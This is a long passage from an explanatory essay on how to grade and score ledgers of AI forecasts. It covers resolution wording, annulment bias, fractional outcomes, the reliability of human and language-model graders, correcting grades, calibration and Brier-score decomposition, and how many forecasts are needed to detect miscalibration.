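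The argument for following the literal wording seems stronger when the criteria clearly cover the case. Polymarket's questions about executive orders resolve to no if an order has not appeared in the official register by noon the next day, even if the president has signed it. These may be bad questions, but nobody who read the rules was misled. If the wording has two natural meanings, the question's purpose is the best guide to which one to use. A keeper should override clear wording only when the result would be absurd. Metaculus gives the example of a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city by 2030. Read literally, it has been true since 1945, but everyone understands that it means a new detonation. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi announces a similar policy for his own questions, preferring the technically correct answer when a question is well specified, unless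 that answer blatantly violates the intent.

This rule doesn't fully settle the Olympiad question, because the question's wording is also unclear. The prize sites may define the event or only be a way to check whether it happened. Metaculus makes the same distinction. It replaces an inadequate source with the nearest equivalent, unless the question is explicitly about what that source publishes. Under that policy, the Olympiad's own confirmation might well have been enough for a "yes".

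A ledger can count one grade for a contested result in its totals and print the other beside it, whereas a betting site needs a single answer because it has to pay somebody.

### When annulment is fair

Traders can exploit the option to annul an entry, even though annulment looks neutral because nobody wins or loses. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* gives the example of someone who asks whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets on yes. If no aliens come, they argue that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens and suggest that refunding everyone would be fairest. A commenter describes a less blatant version, in which a trader notices an ambiguity, says nothing, bets on the more profitable side and demands a cancellation if the ruling goes the other way.

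No money changes hands in a ledger, but one-sided annulment still distorts the scores. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the keeper scores every "yes" but annuls 80% of the "no" outcomes because nobody can prove that the event didn't happen. Among the entries that remain, the share of "yes" outcomes is:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 36%

A forecaster who honestly said 10% would now look far too cautious, and someone who said 36% would get the best score. Annulment is therefore fair only if it is equally likely whichever way the event turns out, which is close to the rule of thumb in the Manifold essay. Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend that test sets of forecasting questions include only those where graders could verify every possible answer. In one published set, at least 3.8% of the questions qualified only because the event happened early. One of these asked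 whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and anyone who knew the question had already been settled could work out that the answer was yes.

The same thing can happen without bad faith. Of AI Digest's four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, two resolved to yes before the company changed its framework, which left the other two ambiguous. Treating those two as ambiguous was reasonable, but it meant that every scored question had resolved to yes. A forecaster who expected few high ratings lost on two questions and got no credit for the others.

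Keepers may also forget that they can wait before scoring a result. In a small Manifold market, *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, the creator asked whether a model would match three scores that OpenAI had announced for o3 in December 2024, using at most a million tokens per question. o3 had used 5.7 billion tokens in total on 100 ARC-AGI puzzles, with 1,024 attempts at each, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The creator thought it had used 5.7 billion on each puzzle. On learning of the mistake, the creator considered cancelling the question, but resolved it to yes because anything else "would feel unfair to the holders".

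The creator then pointed out that the released version of o3 had scored slightly lower on some of the tests, so perhaps no model had matched the announced scores yet. The rules supported this objection, because they set the announced scores as the target even if the final o3 did worse. Fairness to the people holding "yes" was also a weak reason to close the question, since those holding "no" had an equal claim. The deadline was still years away, so the creator could have left the question open until a model passed under every reading. When a capability is improving quickly and the deadline has not passed, waiting is often the simplest solution.

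### Giving a fractional outcome

If the deadline has passed and the graders still disagree, they can express their doubt as a probability. Let q be the probability they give to "yes", perhaps because three graders in five favour it, and let p be the forecast. The expected Brier score has the same form as when a forecaster weighs what to report, except that q is now the graders' probability and not the forecaster's own belief:

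q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast was from the graders' view. The second depends only on the graders, so it is the same for every forecaster and can't change their ranking on that entry. If q is 60%, the second term is 0.24. A forecast of 90% then scores 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25.

The second term should stay in the total, even though it has no effect on the ranking. Without it, a forecaster who said 60% would get a perfect score of zero on an entry that nobody could settle, and people who had forecast many contested entries would look better than those who had forecast clear ones.

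The fraction q should describe doubt about the right answer, whether over the facts or the meaning of the words, and should not give partial credit for coming close. Suppose an entry requires a score of 85% on a test and the best model reaches 84.9%. If the measurement is sound, the answer is no and q is zero. A forecaster who gave the event a 10% chance should then get an excellent 0.01. If the graders set q at 50% because the model nearly made it, this forecaster gets 0.41, the same as someone who said 90%.

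Manifold's policy blurs this distinction because it allows a percentage when the outcome "lies between Yes and No", and the essay on cancellation suggests 75% for something that only partly happened. That can be a fair way to divide stakes between bettors. State of AI Report's half credits also reward closeness, but they do less harm because its forecasts have no probabilities. To reward closeness in a ledger, its keepers should ask forecasters to predict a number and score how far it is from the actual result.

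Graders can also use fractions to avoid a hard decision. When a result is graded 50%, no forecast can score better than 0.25, so a bold forecaster who was right loses most of the credit. Where money is involved, the losing side has good reason to lobby for an even split. If an even split pays 50 cents a share, someone who bought a "yes" share for 5 cents gets back ten times what they paid.

A ledger that uses the log score should cap forecasts before using fractional outcomes, because a single dissenting grader gives a forecast of 100% an infinite expected penalty.

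### How far three entries can move a score

Imagine a ledger with 20 entries. Seventeen have clear outcomes and average 0.18, so their scores add up to 3.06. The forecaster gave the three contested entries 90%, 70% and 20%:

| Forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The most favourable outcomes for the three contested entries are yes, yes and no. They add 0.14, which gives an average of 3.20 / 20 = 0.16. The least favourable outcomes add 1.94, which gives 5.00 / 20 = 0.25. Depending on these three entries, the forecaster could be fairly skilled or no better than someone who says 50% every time. Leaving all three out gives 0.18, which is close to the favourable end of the range.

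Applying one rule to every contested entry considerably narrows the range of possible average scores. Suppose three entries resolve as no, yes and no by the letter of the criteria, and as yes, no and yes by their purpose. Following the letter for all three gives an average of 0.20, and following the purpose gives 0.21. A keeper can reach 0.16 only by choosing different rules for different entries. Recording all three as 50% "yes" gives 0.205, halfway between the results of the two fixed rules.

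If the keeper follows the letter but annuls the 90% forecast, which did badly under it, the average over the remaining 19 entries is 3.19 / 19 = 0.17. That is better than scoring all 20 under the letter or annulling all three contested entries. The keeper might have a plausible reason for the annulment, but the result is the same kind of selection as leaving a miss off a list of successes. Having someone decide on annulments without seeing the forecasts can help prevent this. The ledger should also show what each annulled entry would have scored either way.

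To compare two forecasters, the keeper should calculate the gap between their scores under each reading. Suppose a rival gave the same three contested forecasts but averaged 0.20 on the clear entries. The first forecaster wins by 0.017 under every reading, because their contested forecasts are identical and graded on the same outcomes. Comparing only their ranges, 0.16 to 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.18 to 0.27 for the rival, would not show who is ahead, because the ranges overlap.

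### A procedure for contested entries

Suppose a ledger had used Polymarket's wording for the Olympiad, with a forecast of 30%. Its keeper could handle the dispute like this:

1. Mark the entry as contested once someone offers a reasonable second reading, and keep the mark after grading. As on Metaculus, an objection to the wording should need stronger evidence if nobody raised it before the deadline.
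2. State each reading with its evidence. For "yes", that is the Olympiad president's confirmation. For "no", it is the lack of a winner on either prize site.
3. Apply the rule that the ledger published in advance, which should specify whether a named source defines the event or only helps to check it. If it defines the event, the answer is no and the forecast scores 0.09. If it only helps to check, the answer is yes and the score is 0.49. The ledger should also name an arbiter beforehand for cases the rule doesn't cover. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that was still unclear near the end of 2021, so an arbiter had to make its terms more precise when the answer was almost due.
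4. Publish the range, both for the entry (0.09 to 0.49) and for the forecaster's whole record, next to the official score.
5. Set a date for reviewing the grade. One Polymarket question about earthquakes allowed an extra week for the official source to list a qualifying earthquake, after which another credible source could settle it. A ledger could allow six months for benchmark results, since developers sometimes correct them late. It should review all its contested entries on the same day, so that the keeper can't reopen only the ones that went badly.

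## Who grades, and how grades are corrected

Graders differ in what they stand to gain from a verdict and in the mistakes they tend to make, so a ledger should name its graders and publish enough for readers to check their work.

### What each grader stands to gain

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, which helps when the wording is vague, but they also want a good record. State of AI Report admits this and advises readers to treat its partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". The one-line reasons it publishes can be enough to question a grade. In 2024 it predicted that an app or website made entirely by someone who couldn't code would go viral, for example by reaching the App Store's top 100. It counts the prediction as a hit because Formula Bot, built with a no-code tool, drew 100,000 visitors overnight and made $30,000 in three months. That may be viral enough, but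 without a date readers can't tell whether it happened within the forecast's twelve months.

A forecaster's rival has an incentive to grade harshly and may insist on a technicality, so a rival's concession is unusually good evidence that a forecast came true. For example, Paul Christiano's confirmation of the Olympiad gold meant that he lost his bet, so nobody had reason to suspect him of generous grading. A ledger's keepers can ask the forecaster and a critic to grade each entry separately, and send only their disagreements to someone else.

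Neutral panelists have no stake in the result, but they may lack expertise or patience. Arb Research found some of its graders on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. According to Spicer, Arb's scale gave two points to clearly right predictions, none to clearly wrong ones, and one to anything ambiguous or nearly right. The middle grade therefore didn't distinguish predictions that nobody could settle from those that had narrowly failed.

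*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a Yale thesis, describes how betting sites use paid staff or voters to decide outcomes. At Kalshi, employees check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. The staff have no forecasting record to protect, but careful checking takes time when thousands of markets are open. UMA, which settles Polymarket's disputes, fines token holders who vote for the losing answer. The fine encourages care, but it also gives voters a reason to guess what the others will choose. People challenge only about 1.5% of the outcomes proposed to UMA, so nearly all stand without a vote.

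### Hindsight and blind grading

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Suppose someone forecasts that AI agents will be "common in offices" by December. If several large firms adopt them, a grader may think the forecast obviously meant this and mark it correct. If adoption stalls at the same few firms after a year of bad news, the same grader may decide that "common" obviously meant most offices.

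Knowing the forecaster's name and probability can also bias a grader. A grader who sees that a respected forecaster gave a 90% chance may look for a reading of the forecast under which the event happened, or under which it didn't if the forecaster gave 5%. Hiding both keeps the grader from knowing which verdict would make the forecaster look good.

Hiding the forecaster's name and probability doesn't hide the outcome, so blind grading works best in two steps. One person defines the vague terms before looking at the evidence, and a second person compares the evidence with those definitions without seeing the name or the probability. The ledger's operators can also test whether names affect grades by showing them to half the graders and comparing the results.

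AI Forecast Ledger labels settled verdicts "Verified blind: DeepSeek V4 + Grok — agree". The label doesn't make clear whether the two language models were blind to the forecaster's name, the keeper's verdict or each other's answers. Hiding the name may achieve little with famous claims, because a model judging whether AI wrote 90% of code by 2025 was probably trained on articles that name Dario Amodei and declare him wrong. Grok is also made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the ledger includes a forecast by Musk.

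### How often model graders are wrong

Three tests from 2026 compared language models' verdicts with human decisions:

| Test | Questions compared | Standard | Models' agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100, drawn at random from 1,499 | One expert's careful check | 96% |
| Kota | 1,189 from Kalshi | Kalshi's recorded outcomes | 83% (majority of three models) |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed on Polymarket | UMA's final decisions | 71% to 90% (five models) |

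In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested a system built by their own company, FutureSearch. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion when they disagreed. An expert found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimated an error rate of 4.9% from these four errors, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

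Kota used cheaper models and gave them a fixed packet of up to ten sources, with no way to search for more. Bosse and colleagues had also kept only questions that a model rated very certain to be resolvable by software, so their 96% comes from an easier set. The disputed markets that Wen and colleagues chose were presumably harder than the questions in either of the other tests. Wen and colleagues' test would have marked a model wrong for correctly disagreeing with UMA's voters. None of the three tests measures how often human graders are wrong, because each treats a human decision as the right answer.

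Models often treat missing evidence as a "no". One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 during a period in 2025. It did, but all three models answered no because the packet contained only forecasts from earlier years. Bosse and colleagues describe a similar error on a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports of it and got the answer wrong, because settling the question required searching the official database.

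The agents also had trouble with long PDFs and with pages that load data only after a click. Forecasts about AI often depend on system cards and online leaderboards, so a ledger should let a model return "not enough evidence" and pass the entry to a person.

With AI assistance, the expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question. At that rate, rechecking all 69 forecasts that State of AI Report has graded would take one person about 15 hours, or somewhat longer because many are vague. A ledger of that size doesn't need to rely on model graders, although they can give a cheap second opinion.

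Grading errors also make good and mediocre forecasters look more alike. Suppose a grader records the wrong outcome a share e of the time, and a forecast is a distance d from the true outcome. Its expected Brier score is then:

recorded score = d² + e(1 − 2d)

If an event happens and 5% of grades are wrong, a forecast of 90% gets an expected score of 0.05 instead of 0.01, and a forecast of 70% gets 0.11 instead of 0.09. The gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.06. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) proposes a way to include uncertainty about the recorded outcomes in the scoring, but for a small ledger, rechecking the grades is simpler.

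### Measuring agreement

Two graders who agree on 90% of entries may be doing little better than chance, because two people who mark nearly everything "no" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders mark 100 entries:

| | Second grader: yes | Second grader: no |
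|---|---|---|
| First grader: yes | 5 | 5 |
| First grader: no | 5 | 85 |

Two graders agree on 90 of 100 entries, and each marks 10% of the entries "yes". If they marked entries at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is only moderate. If they had agreed on 45 "yes" and 45 "no" entries, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

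A ledger with three or more graders can use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. According to The Unjournal's *Aggregation of evaluators judgments (modeling)*, values near 1 indicate excellent agreement, values near 0 indicate none, and negative values indicate systematic disagreement.

A raw percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often each grade was given. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 259 disputes ended in each outcome. If four in five had ended in "no", a program that always answered "no" would have matched 80% of them. In Spicer's test, a model gave the same score as Arb to seven of ten predictions, but he had already adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's. A fair test would use another article that he hadn't used to make those adjustments.

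### Why agreeing models may share a mistake

Kappa measures agreement, and graders can agree on a wrong answer. The two Gemini copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions. Since about 29% of all answers were "yes", their kappa was roughly 0.89. The copy with different instructions disagreed with each of the others on about 100 questions, for a kappa of about 0.84. Both values are high, but Bosse and colleagues report that the Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions. The expert thought three of the 100 checked questions should be annulled.

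Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time. The majority vote of Kota's three models was right only 83% of the time, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three models worked out that the cuts would probably exceed that amount, but wrongly answered no because none of their sources confirmed that a bill had become law.

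Disagreement is still a useful warning. The majority verdict of Kota's models was right 88% of the time when they were unanimous and 58% when they split. But unanimous verdicts were far more common, so they accounted for about 114 of the majority's 203 errors. A ledger that sent only split verdicts to a person would leave more than half of the errors unreviewed. Kota suggests accepting only unanimous verdicts given with high confidence, which were 98% correct but covered less than half of the questions.

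Models also share mistakes on tests of knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. These tests required models to answer from memory rather than weigh evidence about an event, so Kota's results are more relevant to a ledger.

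Kota found that the version in which the models debated their answers was right only 76% of the time, a drop of seven percentage points, and concluded that confident wrong models had persuaded correct ones. The thesis's own counts don't support this explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't explain the drop, so most of the gap must have existed before the debate began. The thesis is also inconsistent about which OpenAI model it tested.

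A public ledger that discarded entries when graders disagreed or couldn't settle them would lose many of its hardest ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes 4,763 generated questions, most of which a model with web access checked against the articles they came from. The researchers dropped 2,095 questions that the model couldn't settle or answered differently from the article. This probably made the remaining answers more reliable.

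### Correcting a grade

A corrected grade should appear beside the old one, with a date and a reason. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that a model would reach 85% on a test by the end of December:

| Date | Grade | Brier score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | No | 0.64 | The best published score was 84% |
| 3 March | No, under appeal | 0.64 | A reader reports that the tester has corrected its December results |
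| 20 March | Yes | 0.04 | The corrected score for December is 86% |

If the ledger has 25 entries with an average score of 0.200, this correction lowers the average to 0.176. The keeper should publish both averages, so that anyone who quoted the first can see why it changed.

Existing ledgers do part of this. State of AI Report promises never to revise a verdict quietly, but the people who issue its verdicts would also judge complaints about them. AI Forecast Ledger's history for Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast shows when the keeper withdrew the first grade, but not what was wrong with it. HeroX, a site that hosts contests, gave a fuller explanation when it found that its software had left out the first day's forecast on each question in a forecasting tournament. It told participants that the error had generally changed overall Brier scores by 0.01 or less, then recalculated the leaderboards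 and the scores behind two sets of awards.

An appeal should go to someone other than the original grader, with a deadline for the reply. Even a fair appeals process can bias the record, because forecasters are more likely to complain about an undeserved miss than an undeserved hit. If a ledger has 100 true hits and 100 true misses, and the grader gets five of each wrong, the displayed hit rate is still the correct 50%. If forecasters then successfully appeal the five undeserved misses and nobody questions the undeserved hits, the rate rises to 52.5%. The keeper should also have someone recheck a random sample of all grades, including hits.

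World Monitor, which publishes AI-generated geopolitical forecasts, had to withdraw a whole set of scores. In July 2026 its founder reported an average Brier score of 0.202 on 32 forecasts and promised that nobody would edit them afterwards (Habib 2026, *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*). According to a notice added on 7 October, an audit found that the scorer had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some on a probability other than the one first published.

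Errors in recording a few outcomes could have changed the conclusion. Four of the 32 forecasts had probabilities below 10%, averaging 8%, and the scorer recorded that none of those events had happened. If the scorer had been wrong about two of them, the correct average score would have been about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Another 92 entries had no score because the site had annulled them as too vague to judge.

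Habib left the original figures visible below the notice, added corrections to the passages that misdescribed the method, and linked to a public list of findings and fixes. But the notice gives neither a corrected score nor the number of forecasts each error affected. The article's closing paragraph still quotes the 0.202 without a warning beside it.

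## What calibration can show, and how many forecasts it takes

Even if every forecast is graded correctly, a ledger needs many entries before readers can tell whether its probabilities are well calibrated. A good Brier score doesn't show that they are, because a forecaster can separate likely events from unlikely ones well and still be overconfident, as Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. Someone weighing a 10% risk against the cost of preventing it needs the 10% to be accurate.

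### Building a calibration table

To build a calibration table, sort the settled entries into groups by stated probability and compare each group's average forecast with the share that came true. An invented ledger of 50 entries gives this table:

| Stated probability | Entries | Came true | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 80% | 0 points |
| 30% | 25 | 10 | 40% | 10 points |

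A calibration plot shows each group as a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the 80% point lies on the diagonal and the 30% point lies above it, because those events happened more often than the forecaster expected. An overconfident forecaster's points form a line flatter than the diagonal. For example, events given 90% might happen 75% of the time, and events given 10% might happen 25%.

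Grouping forecasts is easy when forecasters use a few round numbers. Otherwise someone has to choose the boundaries, which can change how well calibrated a forecaster looks. Suppose a forecaster gives five events 65%, of which two happen, and five events 75%, all of which happen. A single group from 60% to 80% has an average forecast of 70% and seven successes in ten, which looks perfect. If the group is split at 70%, the success rate is 25 points below the forecast in the lower half and 25 points above it in the upper half.

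The same thing happens with real forecasts. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan sorted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into nine, ten and eleven groups and got drastically different plots. A 2023 paper with the same main title quotes a review's warning that the choice of groups "enables the analyst to fudge results".

Dimitriadis and colleagues let an algorithm choose the groups. It starts with a separate group for each stated probability and merges neighbours whenever the higher forecast has the lower observed frequency. The analyst no longer chooses the groups, but luck can still affect the result. In the example with ten events, the algorithm would keep both groups and both 25-point gaps. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points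 would stray by chance. A small ledger can avoid most of the grouping problem by accepting only a few probabilities, such as multiples of 10%.

### Murphy's breakdown of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy who wrote *Agentic Forecasting*) showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

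For each group, let w be its share of all entries, p the stated probability and q the observed frequency. Let b be the share of all entries that came true. Then:

calibration error = Σ w(p − q)²

discrimination = Σ w(q − b)²

outcome uncertainty = b(1 − b)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this from the average score within a group, which is (p − q)² + q(1 − q) by the same algebra as for an expected Brier score. Averaging the first term over the groups gives the calibration error. Averaging the second gives b(1 − b) minus the discrimination, because the total variation in outcomes is the variation within groups plus the variation between them.

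In the invented ledger, 30 of the 50 events happened, so b is 0.6:

calibration error = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.8)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.005

discrimination = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04

outcome uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Brier score = 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205

The sum is exact because all the forecasts in a group have the same probability. When a group mixes different probabilities, the three parts may not add up to the Brier score (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*).

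Outcome uncertainty depends only on the events, so forecasters can improve their scores only through the other two parts. Here is how four forecasters would do on the same 50 events:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger's forecaster | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.205 |
| Says 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Swaps the 80% and 30% forecasts | 0.205 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.405 |
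| Foresees every outcome | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but tells readers nothing about which events will happen. Even matching the overall rate takes some knowledge, since nobody knows it beforehand. The forecaster who swaps the forecasts keeps the same discrimination score, because the formula measures only how much the groups differ, not which group got the higher probability. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that someone who is certain and wrong every time gets the maximum discrimination score. Readers therefore need to see both calibration and discrimination.

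Siegert calls a forecast useful if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error, because it then beats a constant forecast of the overall rate. A forecaster can fail this test by misjudging just one kind of event. In his simulated example, events come in six equally common kinds, with chances of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. The forecaster states the first five chances exactly but says 100% for the last kind. The calibration error is 0.034 and the discrimination is 0.029, so always forecasting the overall rate of 30% would score better.

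### When good calibration misleads

Paleka and colleagues wrote about AI forecasters, but their objections to calibration and average Brier scores apply to people too. In one example, 100 cardinals are electing a pope, and a ledger has an entry for each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five favourites wins, so this forecaster's 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, and the more useful forecaster looks less calibrated.

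In this case the Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecaster ahead, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the other. The difference is tiny because nearly all the entries are easy. The log score on the winner's entry separates the two forecasters more clearly, at 3.3 bits against 6.6.

The example arises partly from looking at only one election. If one of the five favourites wins in half of all elections, the 10% forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. But a ledger of AI forecasts may contain only one such race, such as which company will first reach some milestone. Paleka and colleagues add that a similar effect can arise even with unrelated events.

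Paleka and colleagues warn against averaging Brier scores across questions with very different base rates, and mixing such questions also distorts discrimination. Suppose half the entries concern events that happen 5% of the time and half concern events that happen 50% of the time. A forecaster who says 5% or 50% accordingly, and knows nothing else, gets a discrimination score of about 0.05. That is higher than the 0.04 in the invented ledger, but it shows only that the forecaster can tell the two kinds of event apart. Whoever keeps a ledger with both kinds should calculate discrimination separately for each. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, since each has different weaknesses.

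### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each, and 70% is exactly right. The standard error, the typical distance between an observed frequency and the true one, follows from a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for tests of AI models:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.145

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, the standard deviation of the share that happen is about 14 percentage points, or one and a half events. Exactly seven will happen only 27% of the time, and five or fewer will happen 15% of the time.

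Luck also inflates the measured calibration error, because squared gaps can't cancel out. If the forecaster in the invented ledger had been perfectly calibrated, chance alone would have produced a calibration error of 0.0074 on average. The measured error was 0.005, so the 10-point gap in the table is no reason to think the forecaster miscalibrated. Finer groups inflate the error more. With the same 50 entries spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average error of about 0.03. Siegert describes a correction that removes much of this bias, but not all.

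Wang and colleagues report calibration as the average gap, over ten groups of forecasts, between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. On 287 questions, two AI models with similar accuracy had average gaps of 11 and 6 points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average gap of about 6 points by chance if its 287 forecasts were spread evenly over the ten groups, so the model with the smaller gap might have no calibration problem.

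Detecting a moderate calibration error takes far more forecasts than most ledgers contain. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to events that happen 80% of the time. A reader needs about 150 independent forecasts, all at 70%, to have an 80% chance of detecting this error while keeping the chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated forecaster to at most 5%.

| Settled entries, all at 70% | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true rate of 80% |
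|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | None |
| 10 | 14 points | None |
| 20 | 10 points | 7% |
| 30 | 8 points | 12% |
| 50 | 6 points | 31% |
| 70 | 5 points | 45% |
| 150 | 4 points | About 80% |

With five or ten forecasts at 70%, even a perfect record can't show that the probabilities were too low. A calibrated forecaster would get ten out of ten nearly 3% of the time, and a two-sided test allows only 2.5% for errors in each direction. AI Forecast Ledger and the personal ledger *Predictions* each had five settled entries when last counted. State of AI Report gave no probabilities for its 69 graded predictions, but even if it had given each one 70%, the chance of detecting a 10-point error would be less than 50%. A real ledger also spreads its entries over many probabilities, which leaves only a few in each group.

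Comparing forecasters is somewhat easier if both answered the same questions, because hard questions hurt both scores. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. Even so, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster needs about 350 independent forecasts to demonstrate a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's, and about 1,400 for an advantage of 0.01. They assume that the forecaster typically differs from the market price by 15 percentage points. If the forecaster's probabilities were exactly right every time, the expected advantage would be 0.0225, so such a forecaster would need roughly 350 forecasts. They advise against ranking anyone on fewer than 140.

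A forecaster may be miscalibrated even if a small ledger shows no problem. Lee (2026) makes the same point in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* about studies in which people choose between two AI models' answers. If one model wins 56% of an initial 50 comparisons, confirming a lead of that size would take about 730 comparisons, so a study that stops at 500 without a clear winner has not shown that the models are equally good.

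### When one surprise moves many entries

These calculations assume that each entry is independent, but the outcomes of AI forecasts often share a cause. If a new training method makes models much better at reasoning, forecasts about mathematics, coding and company revenue may all turn out too low for that one reason, and counting them as three separate mistakes would count the same surprise three times.

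Suppose each pair of entries has a correlation r. The effective sample size, the number of independent entries that would carry as much information about the average, is then:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty entries with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 3.1 independent entries. At a stated probability of 70%, the standard error of the hit rate rises from 8 percentage points to 26. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. If two events each have a 70% chance, it means that the second has a 79% chance if the first happens and a 49% chance if it doesn't.

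Adding more entries of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between entries. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 entries are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and so are 1,000.

Even a huge record can mislead when its outcomes are correlated. In an example that Paleka and colleagues use to explain gambling in forecasting contests, a hidden coin toss decides whether every flip in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Before the hidden toss, 50% is the right forecast for every flip. But after 10,000 flips, about 67% or 33% will have come up heads, and the forecaster will look badly miscalibrated. The correlation between flips is one ninth, so the 10,000 flips carry about as much information as nine independent ones. To see that 50% was right, a reader needs several series, each with its own hidden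 toss.

The keeper of a ledger can reduce the problem by recording each entry's main cause when it is logged, such as model progress, American politics or the supply of chips. If the 30 entries came from six unrelated causes, with five entries each and a correlation of 0.3 only within each group, they would be worth about 14 independent entries instead of three. A forecast on a new subject therefore adds more to a ledger than another benchmark forecast does. Wang and colleagues followed a similar principle in selecting questions, allowing one main question per family of events.

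Once the entries are grouped, a reader can calculate a clustered standard error. This adjusts the ordinary standard error for each pair of entries in the same group, increasing it if the pair tend to score well or badly together. Miller applied the method to AI models' scores on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

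Another method resamples whole groups. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends it for research on AI conversations, where each group is one conversation. For a ledger, a program draws groups at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the ledger contains. It then recalculates the score and repeats the process thousands of times. Each sample keeps the links between entries because the program never splits a group.

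Suppose a ledger has three groups of ten entries, where the entries in each group share a cause, and the groups' average Brier scores are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35. The overall score is 0.20, which looks better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. But there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three groups from these with replacement, and seven of them give an average score above 0.25. The apparent skill could easily come from which causes happened to be in the ledger.

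With so few groups, even this estimate is rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways to calculate uncertainty for tests with grouped questions. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave ranges containing the true value as often as they should at every sample size tested. A ledger with two or three causes has too little information for any method to give a narrow range.

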